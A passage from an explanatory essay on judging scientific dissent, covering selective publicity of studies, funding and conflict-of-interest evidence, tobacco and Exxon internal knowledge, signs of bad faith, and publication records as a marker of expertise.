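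An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead a careful official. Suppose action B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and the true rate is 60%. Twenty scientists each try it on ten people. Each success multiplies the odds that B is the better action by 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A typical study has six successes and four failures, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

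By chance, about one study in six will have fewer than five successes, so the propagandist can expect to find about three among the twenty. Suppose two have four successes and one has three. The official starts out 25% confident in B and hears directly from two scientists with typical results.

| Evidence the official receives | Effect on the odds | Belief that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 3 | 25% |
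| Two typical studies, from the scientists | × 2.25 × 2.25 | 63% |
| Three unlucky studies, from the propagandist | ÷ 2.25 ÷ 2.25 ÷ 5.06 | 6% |

The official has calculated correctly and read only genuine research, yet ends up more wrong than before. Someone who saw all twenty studies, with about 120 successes and 80 failures, would be practically certain that B is better. If the official had heard from ten typical scientists instead of two, they would still be 98% confident that B is better after the propagandist's three studies.

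Weatherall and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool. Bigger studies also helped, because they gave the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 people per study in the example above, fewer than 2% of studies would come out the wrong way. But adding scientists often made policymakers easier to fool if each still heard from only a few, since a larger field produces more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on.

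A propagandist can also run studies and hide the unwelcome ones. With money for 1,000 observations, the most misleading plan is to run 1,000 studies of one observation each and publish only those that support the false view. Publicizing other researchers' studies that reached the wrong result by chance is cheaper and harder to detect. A journalist who reports one study from each side can unintentionally have a similar but milder effect. In the model, reporting this way never improved policymakers' beliefs and often delayed their acceptance of the truth.

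The model shows that the strategy can work, but not how much it delayed action on smoking. Smoking's popularity and the companies' donations to politicians may also have contributed. The policymakers in the model are also rather credulous, because they treat the propagandist's studies as a fair sample. An official who knew that the sender forwarded only results that helped its case would learn very little from them. When research is shared selectively, the observer therefore needs to know who paid for the publicity. In 1954 the cigarette companies' committee sent a pamphlet of favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The committee's sponsors had signed the Frank Statement that January, so recipients could have discounted the selection at once.

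### How well funding predicts conclusions

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had tobacco industry affiliations, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). They also considered each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, and found that only affiliation predicted the conclusion.

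BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that industry-affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That figure is an odds ratio. Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to find no harm, at 94% against 13% for other authors.

These figures also show that an affiliated reviewer's verdict of "harmless" was weak evidence. Because passive smoking is harmful, the figures give the rate at which each group wrongly called it harmless. If we assume that every reviewer would have called it harmless had that been true, an affiliated reviewer's verdict of "harmless" would raise the odds of harmlessness by a factor of only 31 ÷ 29, or about 1.07. The same verdict from an unaffiliated reviewer would raise them by a factor of 75 ÷ 10, or 7.5. This calculation relies on hindsight, since an observer in 1985 did not know whether passive smoking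 was harmful, but it explains why readers could reasonably treat the two verdicts differently.

In medicine the difference is much smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence, included 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by sponsor. In the pooled results, industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. They did not score worse on the standard checks for bias, and scored better on blinding (keeping people in a trial unaware of who gets which treatment).

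Companies may get more favourable results without any error in their trials, because they test drugs they already have reason to think will work. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or shown convincingly that industry money introduces systematic error, and recommends abandoning the concept of funding bias. But the choice of promising drugs does not easily explain another of Cochrane's findings. In six papers that examined this, industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that matched their own results less often than other studies did, by a ratio of 0.83.

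Comparing trials of the same treatment reduces the problem of comparing different drugs. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, they found no statistically significant difference in estimated effects between commercial and other trials. The studies that looked at commercial funding alone found no exaggeration either. But when the funder had probably influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, trials exaggerated the benefits by 12% on average, with a plausible range of 3% to 21%.

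A larger project by the same group has assembled 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports a preliminary finding from about a fifth of the data that commercially funded trials exaggerate effects by roughly 10%. The effect of funding alone therefore remains uncertain. The evidence for caution is stronger when the funder is also involved in the study.

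Funding is a strong marker in some disputes and a weak one in others, perhaps partly because a reviewer of passive smoking had far more freedom in choosing and interpreting evidence than a company running a randomised trial.

### Lawyers' projects and Willie Soon's contracts

The cigarette companies' research council had a scientific advisory board, as the Frank Statement had promised, but its "special projects" programme bypassed the board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994), the companies' lawyers used the programme in the 1970s and 1980s to steer grants to scores of scientists and organisations whose work might help in court. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines the lawyers' role using internal memos and confidential research reports. In its fraud case against the companies, the US Department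 of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended projects and the companies approved them.

SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* reports that the companies could see papers before the scientists submitted them to journals or regulators. It also reports that the companies' lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, quoted scientists the programme funded in press releases as if they were independent. PBS's *Science to Order* describes an $855,000 project on measuring exposure to secondhand smoke, and says that the programme also paid scientists who testified before Congress and state legislatures.

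A special-projects grant was a much stronger sign of manufactured doubt than tobacco money in general. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) reported that the industry had become one of the largest private funders of outside biomedical research while federal grants were growing scarcer. Many researchers could therefore accept its grants for ordinary reasons, and treating every recipient as a hired dissenter would have misjudged many of them.

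The best-known climate case involves Willie Soon, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics who attributes recent warming mainly to the sun. In February 2015 Justin Gillis and John Schwartz described his contracts in the *New York Times* article *Deeper Ties to Corporate Cash for Doubtful Climate Researcher*, using documents that Greenpeace obtained through freedom of information requests. Soon had received more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests over about a decade. At least $409,000 came from Southern Company, an electricity company that burned a lot of coal, and about $230,000 came from a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch. At least eleven papers that Soon had published since 2008 did not disclose such funding.

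In reports to his funders, Soon used the word "deliverables" for both his papers and testimony he had prepared for Congress. One agreement let Southern Company comment on drafts before publication and barred the Smithsonian from naming the company as a funder without permission. Soon replied that money had never motivated his research. That may be true, since a company practising selective funding would look for a scientist who already believed in the sun's importance. The contracts are still good evidence that he was less independent than his readers could tell, but they don't establish whether his papers, which other climate scientists sharply criticised, were any good.

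### The "follow the money" argument

People who cite contracts like Soon's are usually making an argument with these steps:

1. An interested party pays this expert.
2. In disputes of this kind, experts with such pay support the payer's position more often than independent experts do, even when it is false.
3. So this expert's support for the position is weaker evidence than an independent expert's would be.
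4. So the position is false.

A common objection to using funding as a marker is that it attacks the person and ignores the evidence. James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat met that kind of attack in 2003, when they reported in the *BMJ* that Californians who had never smoked were not significantly more likely to die of tobacco-related diseases if their spouse smoked. A research body funded mainly by tobacco companies had paid for the last part of the work, and the paper disclosed this. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Much of what we've been told about secondhand smoke is wrong* (2024), which gives Enstrom and Kabat's side, complains that critics called the paper industry "disinformation" and mostly did not refer to its data. But some critics did object to the data. The American Cancer Society, which had begun the survey in 1959, argued that second-hand smoke was then so common that a spouse's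 habit was a poor guide to who had breathed it.

A paid expert can be right, so the objection defeats the fourth step but not the third. Anyone who can check the Californian data should do so, and after a thorough check the funding would matter very little. But an outsider who cannot check the data relies on the expert's word and needs to know how reliable it is. A conflict of interest is evidence about that reliability, much as poor eyesight is for an eyewitness, but it does not refute the expert's claim.

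The second step needs its own evidence, and people often skip it. Barnes and Bero provide that evidence for reviews of passive smoking, while the medical trials support only a modest discount. Climate contrarians make the same argument against mainstream scientists, saying that government grants bias them. They would have to show that agencies reward researchers for finding warming and drop those who don't, because a grant alone isn't enough to show bias.

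### Berkeley Earth and the unpaid contrarians

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up Berkeley Earth in 2010 to recheck the world's land temperature record. He took seriously several complaints from contrarians, who said that many weather stations were badly sited, that growing cities had raised the readings, and that researchers had chosen or adjusted the data to suit themselves. The project received $150,000 from the Charles Koch foundation, roughly a quarter of its initial budget of about $620,000. It named its donors before it had results, so anyone judging it by its funding could have predicted trouble, as some climate campaigners did.

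In October 2011 Berkeley Earth reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which closely agreed with earlier groups' findings. The following July, Muller wrote in the *New York Times* that humans were almost entirely the cause. The blogger Anthony Watts, a prominent critic of the temperature record, had promised in March 2011 to accept whatever the project found, but he attacked its methods when the results came.

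The marker is only meant to work more often than not, so one such case does not overturn it. Other donors, including a national laboratory and a fund created by Bill Gates, supplied most of the money, and Koch's foundation had no control over the findings. Muller's conversion was also less dramatic than the headlines suggested. In 2004, while criticising the hockey-stick graph, he had written that he was concerned about global warming and thought human carbon dioxide might contribute. Still, a result that disappoints a funder deserves extra weight, because bias towards the funder cannot explain it.

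Funding can also mislead in the opposite direction, because some contrarians need no payment. Oreskes and Conway argue that Seitz and the other physicists behind the Marshall Institute opposed environmental regulation chiefly because they saw it as a threat to free markets and a step towards socialism. Seitz had taken tobacco money, but on this account his politics explain his position on climate better than payment does. A dissenter can also be both sincere and paid, as Ronald Fisher may have been. Fisher, a statistician, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer and was a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers. No industry seems to have paid for Duesberg's theory of AIDS. The absence of a suspicious funder is therefore weak evidence that a dissenter is independent of a political campaign, and weaker evidence that the dissenter is right.

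### What disclosure does, and when it comes

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named a public agency or gave no funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with public funding. Doctors marked down the rigorous company trials as much as the sloppy ones, even though the description of a trial's methods was better evidence of its quality than its funding was.

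Specialists do not always judge research differently when they learn of a conflict of interest. In a 2019 experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Leslie John and colleagues told some peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest and withheld the information from others. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the two groups gave almost identical ratings, averaging 2.74 out of 5 with disclosure and 2.70 without. The reviewers may have trusted their own reading of the manuscripts, or not known how much to lower their ratings.

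Lay audiences can give too much weight to an alleged conflict of interest. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Ralph Barnes and colleagues showed students and other adults scientific claims together with various attacks on them. Alleging a conflict of interest lowered belief in a claim about as much as alleging outright fraud or attacking the evidence itself, which is far more than such a conflict usually warrants. This effect also gives an industry a reason to accuse honest critics of conflicts of interest.

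Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough, and their own estimates rose too.

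All these experiments assume that the audience learns about the funding in time. About three quarters of the passive smoking reviews did not disclose their funding. Social media research is not much more open today. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals, and found that 49% had ties to technology companies recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules. These ties include joint work and past employment as well as grants. Readers could identify such ties from only 20% of the papers. Of the papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The true figures may be higher, because public records showed only 14% of the years in which journal editors had company funding according to their CVs.

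The terms of funding usually become public after the funder's name does. It was public knowledge in 1954 that cigarette companies paid for their research committee. Their payments for special projects began in 1966, but the lawyers' part in them was not widely known until the early 1990s. Greenpeace publicised Willie Soon's oil and coal money in 2011, four years before the contracts became public. In the medical trials, a funder's influence over the study was a better warning sign than funding alone, but observers can rarely see that influence during a dispute.

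## Signs of good and bad faith

A funder's influence over a study usually stays hidden until a dispute is over, but dissenters argue in public, so observers can see how they do it. People argue in bad faith when they say things they do not believe, or do not care whether what they say is true, but not when they make an honest mistake. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who pay it no attention.

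### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes tests for anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. She would have observers check a speaker's expertise, honesty and willingness to answer critics. On expertise, she ranks people from the layperson, through scientists with doctorates in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field itself. Four things count against a speaker's honesty:

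- a conflict of interest, such as money from somebody with a stake in the claim
- earlier scientific dishonesty, such as plagiarism, faked data or repeatedly citing research that does not support the claim
- misleading statements, including cherry-picked data and quotations taken out of context
- persistently misrepresenting opponents, or falsely accusing them of dishonesty.

A scientist who reports only the convenient part of what they believe is not honest in this sense, even if they never lie. Conflicts of interest are on the list, so an observer who has already discounted a claim because of its funding should not discount it again here.

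Anderson calls the willingness to answer critics "epistemic responsibility". People lack it if they avoid peer review, for example by withholding data without good reason or by going to the press before making their case to experts, or if they keep repeating publicly refuted claims without responding to the refutations. Two further signs are promoting crackpot theories on other subjects and choosing to associate with crackpots. These are cruder signs, because someone can be wrong about one subject and right about another. Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA that laboratories everywhere still use, later doubted that HIV causes AIDS.

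### Repeating a refuted claim

To illustrate the test about refuted claims, Anderson imagines someone who rejects evolution and says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist answers with a series of fossils running from a four-legged land mammal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The person repeats that no such fossils exist. Even a listener who knows nothing about fossils can notice that this ignores the answer. If the person had objected, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles, they would have passed the test because they would have responded to the answer.

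Repetition is informative because people who care whether a claim is true have a reason to answer a serious objection by disputing the evidence, narrowing the claim or dropping it. Someone who only needs the public to keep hearing the claim can ignore the objection, and may do better that way because, according to research Anderson cites, people tend to believe what they have often heard, even when they heard it from someone debunking it.

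Repeating a claim without answering objections can be a sign of bad faith only if the speaker has heard the objections. Even then, a sincere but stubborn scientist may ignore them, so repetition is better evidence of indifference to evidence than of lying. A well-advised campaign can avoid this sign, because the consultants who defend hazardous products for a living answer unwelcome studies in great detail.

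Anderson applies the test to the hockey-stick graph of past temperatures. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated the critics' complaints, found errors in the original work and confirmed its main result in 2006. Other scientists reached the same result by different methods. Some opponents ignored these findings and went on alleging fraud in the 1998 paper. Anyone could learn this history from an encyclopaedia article. Because the academy did find errors, the charge of bad faith fits people still alleging fraud after 2006 much better than it fits the first technical criticism in 2003.

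Anderson thinks her criteria are easy to use, but she also reports evidence that people are more likely to trust experts who agree with them. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, Americans saw photographs and impressive credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%. An observer who finds signs of bad faith in an opponent should therefore look for the same signs in an ally.

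### What the cigarette companies knew

Public statements that contradict what the speaker privately knows are more direct evidence of bad faith. The most thorough examination of such statements is Judge Kessler's 2006 judgment against the cigarette makers. She heard the case for nine months without a jury and made more than 4,000 findings of fact, as she recalled in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016). In a passage quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016), she found that the companies had known many of the facts about smoking for at least 50 years and had denied them "with enormous skill and sophistication".

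The companies appealed. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009) upheld the finding of fraud and set out some of the evidence:

| Subject | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Reynolds scientists described the presence of cancer-causing compounds in cigarettes as "now well established". | Twenty-eight years later, a Reynolds press release called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy". |
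| Addiction | A 1991 Reynolds research report said, "We are basically in the nicotine business." | The president of Philip Morris said that cigarettes were no more addictive than Gummi Bears. |
| Light cigarettes | A 1978 memo at British American Tobacco said that most habitual smokers who switched to a weaker brand took in more smoke to compensate. | The companies advertised the brands as low in tar. |

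William Farone, a scientist who spent eighteen years at Philip Morris, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who denied that smoking causes disease. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they asked how the company should respond, not whether the evidence was sound. In one letter, the public relations chief of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying group, warned its president that a court might find them to be "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". The letter does not admit that the statements were false, but it is hard to imagine an honest sceptic writing it.

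How can a court tell what an executive believed? The D.C. Circuit accepted this chain of inference:

1. A company's research repeatedly shows something, such as that smoking is addictive.
2. Memos inside the company acknowledge it.
3. A senior executive, who could be expected to know about the research, tells the public the opposite.
4. The court may infer that the executive meant to deceive, even if nobody can show that a particular memo reached that person's desk.

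The judges added that reckless disregard for the truth was enough, so an executive who deliberately avoided finding out had no better defence than one who lied.

Two companies took this reasoning to the Supreme Court. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked whether a court could find that a corporation intended to defraud without evidence that any particular individual did. R.J. Reynolds (2010) objected that nobody had found that any individual said something they believed was false, and that much of the speech was opinion about continuing scientific disputes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the cases.

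The D.C. Circuit shared the companies' doubt that a court could establish an intention to deceive by adding together what different employees knew. But it held that Kessler had also relied on what senior people knew, and in some instances she had direct evidence. In 1971 Philip Morris's president, Joseph Cullman, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, though the company's head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier.

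Most of this evidence was hidden from the public until the 1990s, but anyone who heard the companies make two conflicting claims could see the inconsistency without a leaked memo. According to Tompkins County's *US Cigarette Companies Liable for Violating Federal Anti-Racketeering Statute*, Kessler rejected the companies' habit of saying that everybody knew cigarettes were dangerous while also saying that nobody knows what causes lung cancer. The first claim helped the companies against smokers who sued, and the second helped them against regulators.

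### Exxon's projections

In the climate dispute, the private knowledge included numbers that later researchers could check. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) collects every known projection of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. There are sixteen, from seven internal memos and five scientific publications. The company's scientists built or ran the models for twelve of them, usually with outside researchers, and took the other four from published work.

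Supran and colleagues then compared each projection with the warming that followed, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within statistical uncertainty. Ten of the sixteen projections (63%) were accurate. Several came from the same graph, with different assumptions about future emissions. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, ten of twelve (83%) were accurate. A second method, which accounted for the actual increase in greenhouse gases, gave 75% on either count.

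The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent models of the period. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The company's projections averaged 67% by either method, and its scientists' own models averaged 72% to 75%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% by the simpler method.

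The company's public statements were very different. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody yet had "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". He added that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. The company's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable between 1995 and 2005.

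The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of bad faith than they first appear, because nobody at Exxon in 1982 could know that a projection would prove accurate, and an honest manager might have distrusted it. Exxon had projections as good as anyone's, circulated some of them widely among its managers, and then told the public that reasonable projections were impossible. That contradiction is stronger evidence, though still less complete than the tobacco evidence, which includes insiders' testimony about what executives accepted.

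Supran and Oreskes have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies and have given expert help in lawsuits against those companies. Supran and colleagues also had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund. An observer should know about these interests, but the documents are public and other researchers can repeat the calculations.

The internal memos became public in 2015, but part of the gap was visible much earlier. The projection with the highest skill score, 99%, appeared in a 1985 publication by an Exxon scientist and an academic colleague. When Raymond made his claim in 2000, a journalist could have compared it with that paper and two later ones by his company's scientists.

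### Statements against interest

The papers by Exxon's scientists carry extra weight because Exxon sold oil. They are close to statements against interest, which are claims that harm the speaker's finances, position or reputation. Similarly, American courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said outside court, but can admit one if the speaker is unavailable and the remark was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

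For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a cigarette company's scientist who privately thinks smoking is harmless calls it harmless 95% of the time and harmful 5% of the time. One who privately thinks it is harmful still calls it harmless 60% of the time, to keep the job, and admits the harm 40% of the time.

- Hearing "harmless" multiplies the odds that the scientist believes it by 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6.
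- Hearing "harmful" multiplies the odds that the scientist believes it by 40 ÷ 5, or 8.

These odds concern what the speaker believes. They are evidence about smoking only if the speaker is in a position to know its effects. An accountant who resigns from a cigarette company over lung cancer may be sincere but no better informed than anyone else.

To be a sign of good faith, an admission must also really go against the speaker's interests. In March 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the big American cigarette makers, became the first major cigarette company to admit that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. It did so in a settlement with 22 states that limited its exposure to lawsuits which could have ruined it. The admission was true, but it was poor evidence of a change of heart because it was less against Liggett's interests than it appeared. The documents that Liggett agreed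 to hand over were better evidence than the admission.

Dissenters can also suffer for their views. Duesberg lost much of his government funding after he rejected the view that HIV causes AIDS, which is a good reason to think he meant it. However, a claim that ruins a scientist's standing among colleagues may bring fame, lecture fees or political allies elsewhere, so an observer has to consider both the losses and the gains. The same applies to researchers who resign from AI companies to warn about their work.

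### Fisher and Berkson

Ronald Fisher, whom the tobacco manufacturers paid as a consultant, is much harder to classify than the executives. He was among the greatest statisticians of the twentieth century, and researchers in almost every science use methods he devised. He was also a devoted pipe smoker. In 1957, when the *British Medical Journal* called for publicity about the dangers of cigarettes, Fisher wrote to the journal to complain about the creation of "states of frantic alarm".

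Fisher's main argument was that a link between smoking and lung cancer did not prove that one caused the other. Nobody had assigned people at random to smoke or abstain, so smokers might differ from non-smokers in some other way. He suggested that certain genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer, an idea that other researchers could test. He also seized on an early study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, in which smokers with lung cancer were slightly less likely than other patients who smoked to say they inhaled. If smoke caused the disease, the opposite would be expected.

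There are good reasons to think Fisher was sincere. He had argued for decades that experimenters should assign treatments at random, so his objection followed from his earlier work. He proposed a rival explanation, gathered data on twins to support it and published it in *Nature*, where specialists could attack it. Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather, who knew him well, mentioned the consultancy openly in their 1963 memoir for the Royal Society. They thought people who blamed the money had misjudged him, and attributed his position to "his dislike and mistrust of puritanical tendencies of all kinds" and to the comfort he took in tobacco. Yates and Mather were not neutral, but their explanation fits his behaviour.

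Fisher's conduct in the argument was less impressive. He stressed the inhaling result and gave little weight to the growing evidence from other kinds of study. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A hidden trait could explain that whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Fisher seems never to have published an answer. By Anderson's test this counts only mildly against him, since he was nearly seventy and died in 1962.

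Joseph Berkson, a physician who ran medical statistics at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, is an easier case. In 1946 he had shown that studies of hospital patients can produce links that don't exist in the population. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and half of them smoke. If hospitals admit 90% of the smokers but only 45% of the non-smokers, they will have 450 smokers and 225 non-smokers with the disease. Smokers will then make up two thirds of these patients, so smoking will look like a cause when it is not.

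Berkson applied this objection to the early studies of smoking, many of which had used hospital patients. He had published it seven years before the cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel, so it cannot have come from their campaign. Anyone could have checked the publication date in 1955, and it is better evidence of good faith than any claim to be sincere.

By then Doll and Hill, and separately the American Cancer Society, had begun following large numbers of people who were not in hospital, and had found the same link. Berkson changed his argument. These studies showed smokers dying more often from many diseases, and he thought it more likely that the studies were faulty than that one habit did so much damage. Smoking does in fact do that much damage. Berkson had responded to the new evidence, as Anderson would ask, but he kept his conclusion after changing his argument for it. One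 such change is normal in science. If a dissenter's arguments keep changing while the conclusion never does, an observer has more reason to suspect that the conclusion doesn't rest on those arguments.

### Separate verdicts for the campaign and the person

To persuade the public that scientists were divided, the cigarette companies could quote Fisher and Berkson, two eminent statisticians who sincerely disagreed with most of their colleagues, and leave out the replies. Selectively publicizing sincere dissent can manufacture doubt even when every quotation is accurate. Kessler's findings therefore settle the case against the companies but provide almost no evidence about whether Fisher believed what he wrote.

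Anderson describes two climate lists that show the same separation. The Oregon Petition, which began circulating in 1998, claimed more than 31,000 signatures against the consensus on warming. It came with a paper laid out to look as if the National Academy of Sciences had published it in its journal, with a false volume number. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science. Six said they would not sign again, and eight said they had relied on an informal evaluation, which the paper may have influenced. The imitation is strong evidence of bad faith in whoever designed it, but the signers may have been among the people it fooled. The other list, from the Republican minority on a US Senate committee, named more than 700 supposed dissenters. Some of them accepted the consensus and had protested, without success, against being listed.

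Observers who judge dissenting experts by the doubt campaigns that promote their views will call some honest experts frauds. The opposite mistake, judging a campaign by the sincerity of a respected dissenter, helps the campaign more because it makes the campaign look like ordinary scientific debate.

A scientist who is sincere at the start of a dispute may not be sincere twenty years later. Biddle, Kidd and Leuschner (2017), in *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, argue that manufactured doubt can create conditions in which the people working within it develop intellectual vices. A scientist may begin with an honest objection, find that one side applauds every repetition of it, and gradually stop listening to replies.

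### Judging motives by conduct

Oreskes proposed in 2019 that dissent is illegitimate when the scientists behind it act in bad faith and the consensus threatens their own or their sponsors' finances. Biddle and Leuschner had already rejected a similar test because outsiders can hardly establish a scientist's motives. Miller agrees, and points out that Oreskes accepts industry-funded research as long as scientists disclose conflicts of interest and scrutinise the work critically. He argues that her standard therefore depends on whether dissenters submit to scrutiny, not on their motives.

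Observers can learn a good deal from conduct even when they cannot see motives. The D.C. Circuit made the same point about fraud, saying that courts infer a state of mind from circumstances because direct proof is rare. Miller worries that conduct is also hard to judge. Dissenters who seem to ignore criticism may think they answered it years ago, and outsiders often cannot tell whether an answer was adequate.

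An outsider with no scientific training can check whether a quotation is accurate, whether a speaker has told two audiences opposite things, and whether somebody has disguised a pamphlet as a journal article. These checks would have exposed the methods behind the Oregon Petition in 1998. They would not have caught Fisher in 1958, because his errors lay in how he weighed the evidence, and only another specialist could have shown them.

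## Publication record as a marker

Only another specialist could have exposed errors like Fisher's, so an observer needs a way to find out who the specialists are. The obvious way is to look up what a scientist has published, which anyone can do while a dispute is still going on. But a distinguished scientist may know little about the question in dispute, so it helps to separate three things that people look for in a scientist's record:

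- **general eminence**, such as prizes, high office or membership of an academy
- **expertise in the field at issue**, built up over years of research on, say, climate
- **peer-reviewed work on the disputed claim itself**, meaning papers on that exact question that a journal published after other specialists had checked them.

### Frederick Seitz's eminence

Seitz, the physicist who advised R.J. Reynolds and helped found the Marshall Institute, was among the most eminent people who disputed global warming. He had done important early work on the physics of solids, led the US National Academy of Sciences and won the National Medal of Science, but he had not done research on climate.

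In June 1996 Seitz attacked the IPCC's latest report in the *Wall Street Journal*, alleging that its authors had altered a chapter after the reviewers approved it. He mentioned his sixty years in science and his presidency of the academy, and said he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author, replied that the IPCC's rules required him to revise it in response to comments. Readers who took Seitz for an authority on the chapter were mistaking general eminence for research on the disputed claim. They could have discovered the mistake that week by looking for his climate papers.

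Two years later Seitz wrote a letter to accompany the Oregon Petition and signed it as a past president of the academy. The academy's council publicly dissociated itself from the petition. Campaigns can also gather large numbers of apparent experts. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the consensus on climate. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied signing it.

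### Convinced and unconvinced researchers

In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) compared the publication records of 1,372 researchers who had taken a public position on climate. They classed 903 as convinced that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming, because these researchers had helped write the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science or had signed a statement supporting its conclusions. The 472 classed as unconvinced had signed statements disputing those conclusions. Three people were in both groups.

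The team then counted each researcher's climate publications in Google Scholar. About 80% of the unconvinced had fewer than 20, compared with less than 10% of the convinced. The team excluded everyone with fewer than 20, which left 908 researchers, 93 of them unconvinced.

| | Convinced | Unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| Average climate publications, researchers with at least 20 | 119 | 60 |
| Average for the 50 most prolific in each group | 408 | 89 |
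| Share of the 200 most prolific overall | 97.5% | 2.5% |

Scientific American's *Experto Crede* gave 408 and 89 as the averages for the whole groups, which makes the gap look more than twice as large as it was.

Critics objected that most scientists never sign anything, and that the study assumed IPCC authors were convinced. Anderegg and colleagues replied that only one of the 619 IPCC contributors had signed a dissenting statement, while 117 had signed a supporting one, and that leaving out the IPCC authors gave similar results. For scientists who had signed nothing, they pointed to surveys, including one from 2009 in which 97% of active climate researchers said that humans were significantly changing global temperatures. That figure is less reliable than it may seem, because only 77 of the survey's 3,146 respondents were active climate researchers.

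Signatures can also mislead. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Gordon Swaters found his name on a letter against the consensus and withdrew it, and that the oceanographer Carl Wunsch was on the unconvinced list only because a documentary had quoted him selectively. Gavin and Eric (2010), two climate scientists who write for the blog RealClimate, warned in a post that such studies often measure opinion indirectly and define "consensus" poorly.

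Other critics wanted the study to count only researchers who work on detecting warming and attributing it to a cause. This standard, the narrowest of the three, would have helped the critics least. Anderegg and colleagues said that it would shrink the convinced group a great deal, but that they knew of virtually no unconvinced researchers who published on that question.

The study is evidence about expertise but not about honesty, because it put everyone who had signed a dissenting statement into one group, whether they were sincere or paid. Leuschner defends exposing manufactured doubt, but still distinguishes climate scientists who are sceptical about the value of climate models from contrarians who attack the whole field. A short publication record cannot show which kind of dissenter someone is.

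### Contrarians in the media

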